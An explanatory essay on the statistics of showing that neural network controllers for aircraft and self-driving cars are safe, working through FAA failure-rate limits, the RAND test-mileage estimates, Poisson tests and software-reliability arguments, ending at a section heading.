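# Why test flights and test miles cannot by themselves show that a learned controller is safe

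## Learned controllers and the failure rates they must meet

A neural network controller, or learned controller, is a trained neural network whose output steers a vehicle or advises the pilot or system that steers it. Engineers have built such networks for cars and drones. One way to judge whether a learned controller is safe enough to fly an aircraft or drive a car through a city is to let it operate for a long time, count the failures, and compare the count with a standard. This works well for things that fail often. But aircraft and human drivers fail so seldom that a clean record of ordinary length is almost no evidence that a controller is as safe as they are. How long the record must be depends on the failure rate that aircraft rules allow and the rate at which people die on roads where humans drive.

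### What a learned controller is

A common kind of neural network, the feedforward network, is a long arithmetic formula. Numbers that describe the situation pass through layers of nodes, and the last layer gives the output. In the most widely used design, a node with inputs x1 to xn computes max(0, w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b). It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs are close to the wanted ones. In the systems discussed here, the weights stay fixed after training.

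ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, is a much-studied aircraft example. In the model described in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020), the system chooses one of five advisories each second: carry on, turn gently left or right (1.5 degrees per second), or turn hard left or right (3 degrees per second). Its choice depends on the previous advisory and six quantities: the distance to the other aircraft, the bearing to it, its relative heading, the two speeds, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. The original design looks up the advisory in tables that fill more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older avionics. The proposed replacement approximates the tables in about 3 megabytes with 45 neural networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine intervals of time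 to loss of vertical separation.

An engineer can, in principle, check a table entry by entry, but the networks only approximate the table. Clavière and colleagues point out that nobody had proved that the networks prevent a collision from every starting position.

The simplest learned controller for a car takes an image from a forward-facing camera and outputs a steering angle. Its makers train it on recordings of people driving, so that its angle for each recorded image is close to the one the driver chose. If the car drifts a little to the right, the next image shows the lane from a position that careful drivers seldom occupied. The recordings contain few examples like it, so the next steering angle may well be worse. Controller and vehicle form a closed loop, in which each output changes the next input. The same holds in the air. An encounter in the ACAS Xu model can last 20 seconds,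 which means about 20 pieces of advice in a row, each changing the geometry for the next. A network could be nearly right every time and still bring two aircraft within the 500 feet that the model counts as a collision.

Some controllers learn with no right answers to copy, so there is no table to compare the result with. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a proposed flight test in which a network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted leader, while a safety pilot sat ready to take over. The network learns by reinforcement learning. It tries actions in simulation, thousands to millions of times, and the training procedure adjusts its weights towards whatever earns more reward.

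With hand-written software, an engineer can find the line that makes the aircraft turn left and ask why it is there. The code that runs a neural network is a few short loops of multiplication and addition, much the same whatever the network has learned to do. The network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights, and a reviewer could explain the meaning of hardly any of them. Clavière and colleagues add two difficulties that better tools for interpreting the weights would not remove. A network is usually specified by a set of examples, which give the right answer only for isolated inputs. Even with a complete specification, training would not guarantee that the network met it.

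### The aircraft limit

US rules for airliners classify "failure conditions" by their effects. A failure condition is the state of the aircraft and the people in or near it that results from one or more failures or errors. The regulation requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" but doesn't give a number. The numbers come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes one accepted way of complying.

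| Class | Effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slight extra work for the crew | About 10^-3 or less, with no calculation required |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or significant extra work; possibly injuries | About 10^-5 or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10^-7 or less |
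| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 10^-9 or less |

A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The probability in the table is the predicted number of times the condition will occur over the whole life of every airplane of the type, divided by all the hours those airplanes will fly. If a type has 1,000 airplanes that each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours, and at 10^-9 per hour the expected number of catastrophes from that one condition is 0.06. The limit therefore comes close to requiring that the condition never occur in the life of the type, which is roughly how the circular words it.

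The 10^-9 figure goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA, British regulators in the 1960s put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore set a limit of 10^-7 per hour for all system failures combined. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per hour. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and warns that its numbers are not accident-rate goals.

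A calculated 10^-9 is also not enough because, with narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is. Designers normally meet this requirement with redundancy, but three copies of the same network will produce the same wrong output for the same input. The FAA treats failures as one failure when the applicant cannot show that they are independent.

The limit on a controller's failure rate depends on what happens when the controller is wrong. The FAA lets applicants consider the crew's ability to notice and correct a fault. A network that advises a pilot could therefore fall into a less severe failure class than one that moves the control surfaces itself, provided the pilot has the time and information to overrule it.

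For conventional airborne software, developers show compliance by following the industry standard DO-178C rather than by flying a billion hours. They write down requirements, trace the code to them, review both, and show that their tests have exercised the code, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. Approval rests on this work, not on a measured failure rate. A learned controller fits the process badly because it has no full list of requirements to trace, and because a few tests can run every line of its code while covering only a small fraction of the situations it will meet. Regulators and standards bodies have therefore been working on separate rules for machine learning.

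### The human benchmark on the road

Self-driving cars are usually compared with human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) gives the best-known estimate of the test miles needed, which is hundreds of millions or more. It starts from the US record for 2013, when 32,719 people died over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death every 92 million miles.

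The rate has since risen and then fallen. Official figures in the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) report *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) put it at 1.38 in 2021, 1.19 in 2024 and a projected 1.10 in 2025. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) gives the latest estimate, 1.02 for January to June 2026. That is not quite comparable with a full-year figure because the rate is usually higher in the second half of a year. In 2025 it was 1.05 for the first half and 1.10 for the full year. The 2013 rate is therefore still a fair approximation of the current one, though somewhat by luck.

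These figures cover drivers, passengers and people outside the vehicle, such as pedestrians, who die within 30 days of a crash. They include crashes involving drunk, speeding and exhausted drivers. Whether a driverless car should have to be safer than all human drivers or only sober and attentive ones is a policy choice, and it changes the benchmark.

### Both targets in one unit

Road statistics count miles and aircraft rules count hours, so a comparison needs a speed:

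deaths per hour = deaths per mile × miles per hour

At 25 mph, the 2013 road rate of 1.09 × 10^-8 deaths per mile equals about 2.7 × 10^-7 deaths per hour, or about 270 times the aircraft limit of 10^-9 per hour. The estimated rate for the first half of 2026 is about 2.6 × 10^-7 deaths per hour, or 255 times the limit. At the same speed, a rate of 10^-9 per hour equals one event in 25 billion miles.

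The hourly road rate depends on an assumed speed. Kalra and Paddock used 25 mph for an imaginary test fleet running day and night, and at 50 mph the rate would double. A bigger problem is that the road figure covers deaths from every cause, while the aircraft figure is a limit on one of many failure conditions, a single occurrence of which may kill everyone on board. If each of the 100 conditions that the British regulators assumed occurred at its maximum allowed rate, the total would be 10^-7 per hour, and the road rate would be less than three times that.

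The factor of 270 is therefore a better guide to the difference in the burden of proof than to how much safer flying is than driving. A network that drives a car replaces the whole driver, so its maker can compare its record with all the mistakes human drivers make. A network in an airliner is one of many systems and is allowed only a share of the aircraft's total risk.

### The vocabulary of a safety record

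A failure rate is the expected number of failures of a stated kind per mile or per flight hour. The rate varies greatly with the kind of failure counted. For American drivers, Kalra and Paddock give 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. A network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, so its failure rate reflects how often traffic, weather or other aircraft produce a situation that the network handles badly.

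Exposure means the miles or hours over which failures are counted. (The FAA uses "exposure time" differently, for the period in which a fault could be present without anyone knowing.) One can learn little from a million miles of exposure without knowing where the car drove them. A system's operational design domain is the places, weather, speeds and traffic in which it is designed to work. Kalra and Paddock used the national death rate because they were considering cars that could drive anywhere a human can. A fleet with a narrower domain needs its own benchmark, the human rate for the same sort of driving. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA estimates 0.49 deaths per 100 million miles in Massachusetts, 1.60 in Mississippi and 0.99 nationally. A car that matched the national average would have about twice the death rate of Massachusetts drivers and a much lower rate than Mississippi drivers.

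Because failures are rare and partly a matter of luck, a test record gives only a range for the true failure rate. A confidence level measures how reliable the method of finding that range is. If a method gives an upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence, and people could repeat the whole trial many times, the limit would lie above the true rate in at least 95% of the repeats. This is a weaker claim than a 95% probability that the particular car on the road is safe, though people often read it that way. Kalra and Paddock note that 95% and 99% are common choices, while carmakers sometimes use 50% when they test components.

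The opposite mistake is to miss a real improvement, which can happen when a car is safer than human drivers but its record is too short to show it. The power of a trial is the chance that it detects an improvement of a given size when the improvement is real. A trial with 80% power has a one in five chance of missing that improvement.

A short record without a fatal crash is weak evidence that a self-driving car is safe. From 2009 to 2015, Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with trained operators at the wheel, and had no fatal crashes. At the 2013 fatality rate for human drivers, one would expect 0.014 deaths over that distance. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would still have had about an 87% chance of driving that far without a fatal crash.

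## How many miles of test driving the statistics require

How many miles Google's cars would have needed depends on what the test is meant to show. Kalra and Paddock calculated the miles it would take to show that the rate is below a limit, to measure the rate, and to show that the car is safer than human drivers. Their answers for deaths range from 275 million miles to more than 200 billion.

To turn miles into years, they imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving at 25 mph all day, every day. Such a fleet covers 100 × 25 × 24 × 365 = 21.9 million miles a year. No known fleet was that large in 2016, when Google had 55 cars. The biggest driverless fleets now have well over 100 cars, so the estimates in years are more out of date than the estimates in miles.

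### A record without a death

The required mileage is lowest if the test cars cause no deaths. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile, so that R = 1 − F is the chance of driving a mile without one. If every mile is equally dangerous and independent of the others, the chance of driving n miles without a death is R^n. Real traffic doesn't quite meet these assumptions, but they make the calculation possible.

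Now take a car exactly as deadly as human drivers were in 2013, with F = 1.09 × 10^-8. A clean record is good evidence of something better only if such a car would seldom have produced it. At 95% confidence, "seldom" means no more than 5% of the time, so the test must be long enough to bring R^n down to 0.05. For any confidence level C:

C = 1 − R^n, and therefore n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Since ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(R) is −1.09 × 10^-8, n is 275 million miles. The imaginary fleet would take 12.5 years to drive that far. American drivers together cover nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so they drive the same distance in about 48 minutes.

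There is a shortcut. For a very small F, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, and 2.996 is almost 3, so

n ≈ 3 / F

The test has to cover the distance over which a car with a death rate at the limit would kill three people on average. Such a car would have only a 5% chance of killing nobody over that distance. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces in the medical literature to 1975. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the 95% upper confidence limit on its frequency is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000.

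The factor of 3 applies at 95% confidence. At 99%, the factor is 4.6, which requires 422 million miles. At 50%, a level carmakers sometimes accept for components, it is 0.69, which requires 64 million. Smith made a similar estimate in *Driving at Perfection* (2012), four years before the RAND report. He counted vehicles in fatal crashes rather than deaths and arrived at 300 million miles at 99% confidence.

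The choice of limit matters at least as much as the confidence level. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test…*, redid the calculation for Germany, where traffic killed 4.0 people per billion kilometres in 2019, or 0.64 per 100 million miles. Because this is well below the American rate, the clean record must be longer, at 750 million kilometres (about 465 million miles). They also assumed, admittedly without much justification, that people would want a machine to be 10 to 100 times safer than a human driver, which multiplies the distance by the same factor, into the billions. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses a milder target, half of a human rate of 1.42 deaths per 100 million miles. The formula gives 422 million miles for that target, and a safety factor of 2 raises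 this to 844 million.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives a well-known and much lower estimate of 30 million miles to show that a car matches human drivers. It assumes one fatal accident per million hours of human driving at 30 mph, or one per 30 million miles, which is about three times the US death rate. It also uses 1/F miles instead of 3/F, which lowers the confidence to 63%. Together, these two choices explain the ninefold gap between 30 million and 275 million miles.

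A test that allows no deaths would also fail many cars that are safer than human drivers. Over 275 million miles, a car twice as safe as human drivers would cause 1.5 deaths on average, so its chance of causing none is e^-1.5, or 22%. Even a car ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. A death during the test therefore doesn't show that the car is worse than a human driver. Kalra and Paddock treat 275 million miles as a lower bound because they expected real cars to sometimes kill people.

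### Measuring the rate

Suppose instead that the aim is to find out what the fatality rate is. The obvious estimate is the number of deaths, x, divided by the miles, n. The uncertainty comes from the luck in x. When rare events happen independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. For large counts, the 95% range is therefore roughly

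x ± 1.96 √x

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle. As a fraction of x, the margin is 1.96 / √x. To bring it down to 20%, one needs

x = (1.96 / 0.2)^2 = 96 deaths

At the human rate, the cars would drive 96 / (1.09 × 10^-8) = 8.8 billion miles before causing 96 deaths, which would take the imaginary fleet 400 years. Requiring this test before sale would defeat its purpose, because the cars would have to kill 96 people to complete it.

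Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of deaths needed, so estimating the rate to within 10% takes 384 deaths and 35 billion miles, and estimating it to within 5% takes 1,537 deaths and 141 billion miles. A safer car also needs more miles, because measuring its rate to within 20% still takes 96 deaths. If it were five times as safe as human drivers, that would take 44 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock infer that these cars become harder to assess as they improve. That is true of measuring the rate, but showing that a car is safer than human drivers gets easier as the car improves.

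### Showing that the car is safer than human drivers

Call the human rate H and the car's true rate L. The test succeeds if the upper limit on the car's measured rate falls below the human one:

(x + 1.645 √x) / n < H

The multiplier is 1.645 this time because only one side matters: 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. Over n miles the car will cause nL deaths on average. Putting nL in place of x, and asking when the two sides are equal, gives

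nL + 1.645 √(nL) = nH

n = L × (1.645 / (H − L))^2

For a car 20% safer than human drivers, L is 0.872 × 10^-8 and n is 4.97 billion miles. Over that distance human drivers would kill 54 people on average and the car 43. This gap of 11 deaths is only just large enough to distinguish from chance, because the standard deviation of a count that averages 43 is 6.6, and 1.645 × 6.6 is also about 11.

Five billion miles isn't really enough, either. The derivation supposes that the number of deaths comes out exactly at its average. About half the time it will be higher and the car will fail the test, so the power is only 50%. For 80% power, the gap has to leave room for bad luck. A normally distributed count stays below its average plus 0.842 standard deviations 80% of the time, so Kalra and Paddock add 0.842 to the multiplier:

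n = L × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − L))^2 = 11.3 billion miles

The fleet would need 518 years. Kalra and Paddock also ran the three calculations for injuries and crashes, with these results at 95% confidence:

| Aim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, with no failures at all, that the rate is no higher than the human one | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
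| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Detect a 20% improvement on human drivers with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Every formula divides by the benchmark rate, so injuries, which are about 71 times as common as deaths, need about one seventy-first of the miles. The short times in the top row are mostly theoretical because they require a fleet to drive millions of miles without an injury or crash. Google's cars had 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles, two of them with injuries. Seven of the 11 were too minor for a report to California's motor vehicle department. A test fleet records every crash, however minor, but human drivers leave many unreported, so comparing the fleet with the reported human rate could make a good car look bad. Kalra and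 Paddock give 382 crashes per 100 million miles as a possible true rate for human drivers, twice the reported one.

The "hundreds of billions of miles" in the RAND report's summary is more than any figure in the table because it depends on the strictest settings. Detecting a 5% improvement in the death rate with 80% power takes 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the fleet, and estimating the rate to within 5% takes 141 billion miles. Both results are correct, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a car on the road could reasonably ask for less. For deaths, "hundreds of millions to about ten billion miles" better describes the more ordinary requirements.

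### How much the size of the improvement matters

If the car is safer by a fraction A, then L = (1 − A)H, and the formula for 80% power simplifies to

n = 567 million miles × (1 − A) / A^2

Because A^2 is in the denominator, small improvements take far more miles to detect than large ones. The fraction is 380 for A = 0.05, 20 for A = 0.2, and 2 for A = 0.5.

For a car 80% safer than human drivers, the fraction is 0.2 / 0.64 = 0.3125 and the answer is 177 million miles. This cannot be right, because even a car that killed nobody would need to drive 275 million miles. A car as deadly as human drivers would cause 1.93 deaths on average over 177 million miles and would have a 14% chance of causing none, so a perfect record over that distance would fall well short of 95% confidence.

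The error comes from using the bell curve, which describes a count well only when the count is large. Kalra and Paddock recommend it for more than 30 expected failures, but the safer car would cause an average of 0.39 deaths in 177 million miles. By their rule, the formula is unreliable for improvements above about 31%, yet they apply it to improvements of up to 90%.

The remedy is to use the Poisson distribution directly. If the average number of deaths is m, the chance of seeing k or fewer is

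e^-m × (1 + m + m^2/2 + … + m^k/k!)

One first decides how many deaths the test will allow. Then one finds the distance at which a car as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of staying within the allowance. Finally, one works out how often the safer car would pass. For a car that is 80% safer:

| Deaths allowed | Average deaths at the human rate | Miles | Chance that the safer car passes |
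|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million | 55% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million | 75% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million | 87% |

In the bottom row, the chance of two or fewer deaths at the human rate is e^-6.30 × (1 + 6.30 + 19.8), or 0.05. The safer car causes a fifth as many deaths, 1.26 on average, so its chance is e^-1.26 × (1 + 1.26 + 0.79), or 0.87. Because deaths come in whole numbers, no test gives exactly 80% power. The shortest test that gives at least 80% is about 580 million miles, more than three times what the normal formula gives.

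The company has to decide before the test begins how many deaths the test will allow. If it plans for 275 million miles and extends the test each time somebody dies, it gives itself several chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The same method gives exact answers for other improvements. Each distance below is for 95% confidence and at least 80% power:

| Improvement on the human death rate | Normal formula | Average deaths the car causes over that distance | Exact Poisson test |
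|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion miles | 2,230 | 222 billion miles |
| 20% | 11.3 billion | 99 | 12.9 billion |
| 50% | 1.13 billion | 6 | 1.78 billion |
| 80% | 177 million | 0.4 | 578 million |
| 90% | 70 million | 0.08 | 435 million |

Whether test driving can show that a car is safer than human drivers therefore depends a good deal on how safe the car is. Showing a 20% improvement takes about 22 times as many miles as showing an 80% improvement. If driverless cars are only slightly better than people, no developer will show it from deaths before putting the cars on sale. If they prevent four deaths in five, a large fleet in commercial service could show it within years, though a small test fleet still could not. Kalra and Paddock wrote that no improvement between 5% and 90% would be practical to demonstrate with 100 cars. Their formula doesn't really support this for a 90% improvement,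 since it requires 70 million miles, which the 100 cars would drive in a little over three years. The exact test does support it, since it requires 435 million miles, which would take them 20 years.

The exact test needs only 8.2 million miles to show an 80% improvement for injuries and 3.3 million for reported crashes. Paddock therefore overgeneralized in RAND's announcement, *Autonomous vehicles cannot be test-driven enough miles to demonstrate their safety* (2016), by saying that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. That is clearly true for deaths, but for injuries it depends on how much better the car is.

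### Starting with some evidence already in hand

All the figures so far use only the driving record. An engineer who has inspected the car, or run it in simulation, may already have some reason to think it is safe. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how much that evidence could shorten the road test.

In their example, an assessor is 90% sure before the test that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, and has no opinion about the other 10%. To be cautious, they use the belief that fits this description and gives the least favourable result. For a record without deaths, that is a 90% chance that the car is exactly 100 times safer and a 10% chance that it is slightly worse than a human driver. The odds in the car's favour start at 9 to 1, and 95% certainty requires 19 to 1. The very safe car must therefore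 be 19/9, or 2.1, times as likely as the worse one to produce a clean record. The ratio reaches 2.1 after 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure.

If the assessor starts only 10% sure, the record has to shift the odds from 1 to 9 to 19 to 1, a factor of 171, and the distance rises to 476 million miles. (The 95% here is a probability that this particular car is safe enough, which the RAND confidence level is not.)

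In the favourable case, 69 million miles of driving raise the assessor's certainty only from 90% to 95%. The saving therefore depends mostly on other evidence, which must justify being 90% sure of a hundredfold improvement before the car has driven a mile on public roads. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence might come from simple safety systems, separate from the learned controller, that can stop the car and that engineers can check by conventional methods.

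### What Kalra and Paddock concluded

Kalra and Paddock considered their mileage estimates optimistic because they had treated the human rate as a known constant. One year's deaths give only an estimate of that rate, and reports of injuries and crashes are incomplete. Accounting for this uncertainty would raise the number of miles required. For deaths, the random error in a single year is small, about 0.6% on 32,719 deaths, and change over time matters much more. The US rate fell 37%, from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car 20% safer than the drivers of 1994 would have been more dangerous than the drivers of 2013.

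In the journal version of their study, published later in 2016, Kalra and Paddock add that developers improve their cars during a long test. Because the car has changed by the end, demonstrating its safety may take still more miles.

They also describe a way to reduce the miles required. A regulator might accept a car that is at most slightly worse than human drivers, expecting it to turn out better. This widens the gap between the car's true rate and the limit it must stay under. If the regulator tolerated a rate 10% above the human one, a car that was truly 20% safer could pass with 5 billion miles instead of 11.3 billion, by the same formula and with the same 80% power. However, some cars slightly worse than human drivers would also pass.

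Their main conclusion is that developers cannot "drive their way to safety". Of the three kinds of failure, they thought only crashes were common enough for statistical comparison to be feasible, and even that might take years. They called for other methods alongside road tests, such as accelerated testing, simulation, mathematical modelling, staged scenarios and closer testing of hardware and software. Even with these methods, they thought it might be impossible to establish the safety of driverless cars before the public began to use them.

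That leaves regulators to decide with incomplete evidence. Kalra and Paddock proposed pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers would share the liability for accidents. They also wanted adaptive regulation, with rules that require the collection of new evidence, set dates for a safety board to review it, and let regulators change the requirements in response. Under such rules, much of the mileage needed for the statistics would come from cars already carrying the public.

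## How many flight hours the statistics require

The formulas for road tests contain nothing specific to cars. They need a unit of exposure and a failure rate to test against, so one can replace miles with flight hours and the human death rate with 10^-9 per hour, the usual limit for a catastrophic failure condition. The shortest test is again one with no failures. At 95% confidence it lasts

n ≈ 3 / 10^-9 = 3 billion hours

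It would take 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop about 340 years to log the roughly 3 billion hours required. The equivalent road test, 275 million miles, takes 11 million hours at 25 mph, so the flight test requires about 270 times as many hours.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Flight hours | Time for 1,000 aircraft flying without pause |
|---|---|---|
| Show, with no failures at all, that the rate is no higher than 10^-9 | 3 billion | 340 years |
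| Measure a rate of 10^-9 to within 20% | 96 billion | 11,000 years |
| Detect a rate 20% below 10^-9 with 80% power | 124 billion | 14,000 years |

The bottom row comes from the normal formula, and the exact Poisson test gives about 140 billion hours.

An applicant for certification has to show only that the rate is within the limit, so the top row applies. As with road testing, the hours in that row are a minimum, because even a controller whose rate is a tenth of the limit would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

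A fleet of 1,000 airplanes might fly 60 million hours in its lifetime, one-fiftieth of the hours the test requires. Even if none of them ever had the failure, those hours would only show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5 × 10^-8 per hour, which is 50 times the limit. Pooling the world's airliners would still take 40 years, assuming 25,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year (round numbers, for illustration) and all carry the same controller.

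### Which failure classes flight tests can reach

The FAA circular sets looser limits for milder classes of failure, and the required flight hours fall in proportion. The last two columns below are based on 10 test aircraft each flying 1,000 hours a year, and 1,000 airliners in service each flying 3,000 hours a year.

| Class | Limit per flight hour | Hours without a failure | 10 test aircraft | 1,000 airliners in service |
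|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10^-3 | 3,000 | 4 months | 9 hours |
| Major | 10^-5 | 300,000 | 30 years | 5 weeks |
| Hazardous | 10^-7 | 30 million | 3,000 years | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 10^-9 | 3 billion | 300,000 years | 1,000 years |

Before an aircraft enters service, flight testing can easily confirm only the limit for minor failures, the one class here for which the FAA asks for no calculation. Confirming the limit for major failures would take a very large test programme or a few weeks of airline service. A network that only advises a pilot might fall in this class, if the applicant can show that the pilot would catch its mistakes. For hazardous failures, the evidence could arrive about halfway through the life of the fleet.

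Thirty million hours without a catastrophic failure of any kind would support the British regulators' original total of 10^-7 per hour. Counting all catastrophic failures together in this way could shorten the test, but it would not show that a particular controller stayed within its own share of that total, since one bad system could account for nearly all of it.

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency plans to apply the same figure, 10^-9 per hour, to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. Air taxis make short trips, and a new type starts with a small fleet, so flight hours would build up slowly.

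### Where "hundreds of billions of hours" comes from

In the literature on learned flight controllers, Hobbs and colleagues give a much larger figure. They write that traditional verification of an autonomous controller "may require hundreds of billions of hours of testing to assure safety", and use this to argue for run-time assurance, a separate monitor that overrides the network when necessary. For the figure, they cite the journal version of the RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, which is about cars and gives its figures in miles, not hours.

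The citation does not support the number. The largest requirement Kalra and Paddock calculate is 215 billion miles, to detect a 5% improvement in the death rate. At their assumed 25 mph, that is 8.6 billion hours. Even 100 billion hours would require the cars to average about 2 mph. Someone most likely wrote "hours" instead of "miles".

The aircraft limit gives numbers of roughly that size only for measuring the failure rate or comparing it with a slightly different one. Measuring a rate of 10^-9 per flight hour takes 96 billion hours for 20% precision and 384 billion for 10%. Showing that the rate is within the limit takes 3 billion hours. Also, a limit written for airliners doesn't automatically apply to a military wingman.

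The mistake barely weakens Hobbs and colleagues' argument, because nobody can fly 3 billion test hours either. It would matter more to someone trying to make up the missing hours by other means, because their target would be up to a hundred times too high.

### Testing software until it fails

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, worked through the aviation problem 25 years before the RAND report. They gave an early form of the argument in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991) and the full version in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They had ordinary hand-written programs in mind, but their argument about testing applies equally to a neural network because it treats the program as a black box that takes inputs and gives right or wrong outputs.

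Butler and Finelli's example is a flight computer whose chance of failing during a 10-hour flight must be at most 10^-9. That is 10^-10 per hour, ten times stricter than the limit used above. A computer that just met this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Testing one computer for that long would take 1.14 million years. Ten computers would take 114,000 years, and 10,000 would take 114. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

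A test can go faster than real time if the program seldom has to act. Let K be the number of inputs per hour in service, t the length of the flight in hours, P the allowed chance of failure per flight, and R the time it takes to test one input. The chance of failure per input must be about P / (K × t), so the expected testing time until the first failure is

D = R × K × t / P

If each input takes 0.1 seconds to test, a system that receives one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing, and one that receives an input each minute would need 1,900 years. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so it would again need 1.14 million years. Someone also has to check whether each output was right, and Butler and Finelli expected checking to take longer than running the program.

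### Counting on the bugs running out

When a program fails, developers usually fix the bug and test again. A reliability-growth model uses the history of these failures and fixes to predict how reliable the latest version is, so developers don't have to test that version from scratch.

Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which Nagel and Skrivan removed bugs one at a time from six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these probabilities implies that each fix divides the chance of failure by about 4.

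The flight computer handles 360,000 inputs in ten hours, so its chance of failure per input can be at most 10^-9 / 360,000, or 2.8 × 10^-15. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would be enough. But testers have to find a bug before they can fix it, and the 23rd would appear about once in 10^14 inputs. At ten inputs a second, finding it would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The growth model reduces the 1.14 million years, but not by enough to be useful.

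It also assumes that the trend will continue, and there were already signs that it would not. The last three fixes in the data each divided the chance of failure by only 1.2 to 1.8. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) describes the same diminishing returns in every data set that Littlewood's research centre had analysed. In one command and control system, 12 times as much testing multiplied the average time to the next failure by less than 4.

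Testing finds frequent bugs first, so the ones that remain are hard to find and hardly worth finding individually. Littlewood cites IBM data in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of running. A program can contain a great many such faults.

Littlewood's more serious objection is that any fix may introduce a new bug, possibly a worse one. For safety-critical software, he recommends treating the program as new after each fix and counting only the failure-free time since then. That seems at least as sensible for a neural network, because retraining it to fix one failure can change its behaviour in unrelated situations.

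### Redundant versions

Engineers make hardware reliable by installing several copies of a part, and the software equivalent is N-version programming. Separate teams write N programs to the same specification, the computer runs them all, and the majority output wins. The attraction is in the arithmetic. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the chance that a given pair fails on the same run is 10^-12. There are three pairs, so the chance that the vote goes wrong is about 3 × 10^-12. At one run a second, that is

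3,600 × 3 × 10^-12 ≈ 10^-8 per hour

Testing each version is easy by comparison. If a version completes three million runs without a failure, which takes about five weeks at one run per second, we can be 95% confident that it fails no more than once per million runs.

If the versions do not fail independently, the calculation is worthless. Butler and Finelli put the chance of failure in that hour anywhere between zero and about 10^-2. They also explain why testing cannot settle the matter. Two versions failing together are enough to defeat the vote, so

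P(system fails) ≥ P(versions 1 and 2 both fail)

and the same goes for the other pairs. A system can be below 10^-9 only if every pair's joint failure rate is also below 10^-9. To measure such a rate directly, one needs the billions of hours that the redundancy was meant to avoid.

A shorter test can show that unreliable programs fail together, but it cannot rule out joint failures in very reliable ones and could easily mislead testers. Suppose each version fails at a rate of 10^-5 per hour. If failures were independent, each pair would fail together at a rate of 10^-10 per hour. If the true rate of joint failures were 10^-7 per hour, a test lasting 100 years would still have a 92% chance of producing none. The testers might then assume independence and estimate the system's failure rate at 3 × 10^-10 per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

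### The Knight and Leveson experiment

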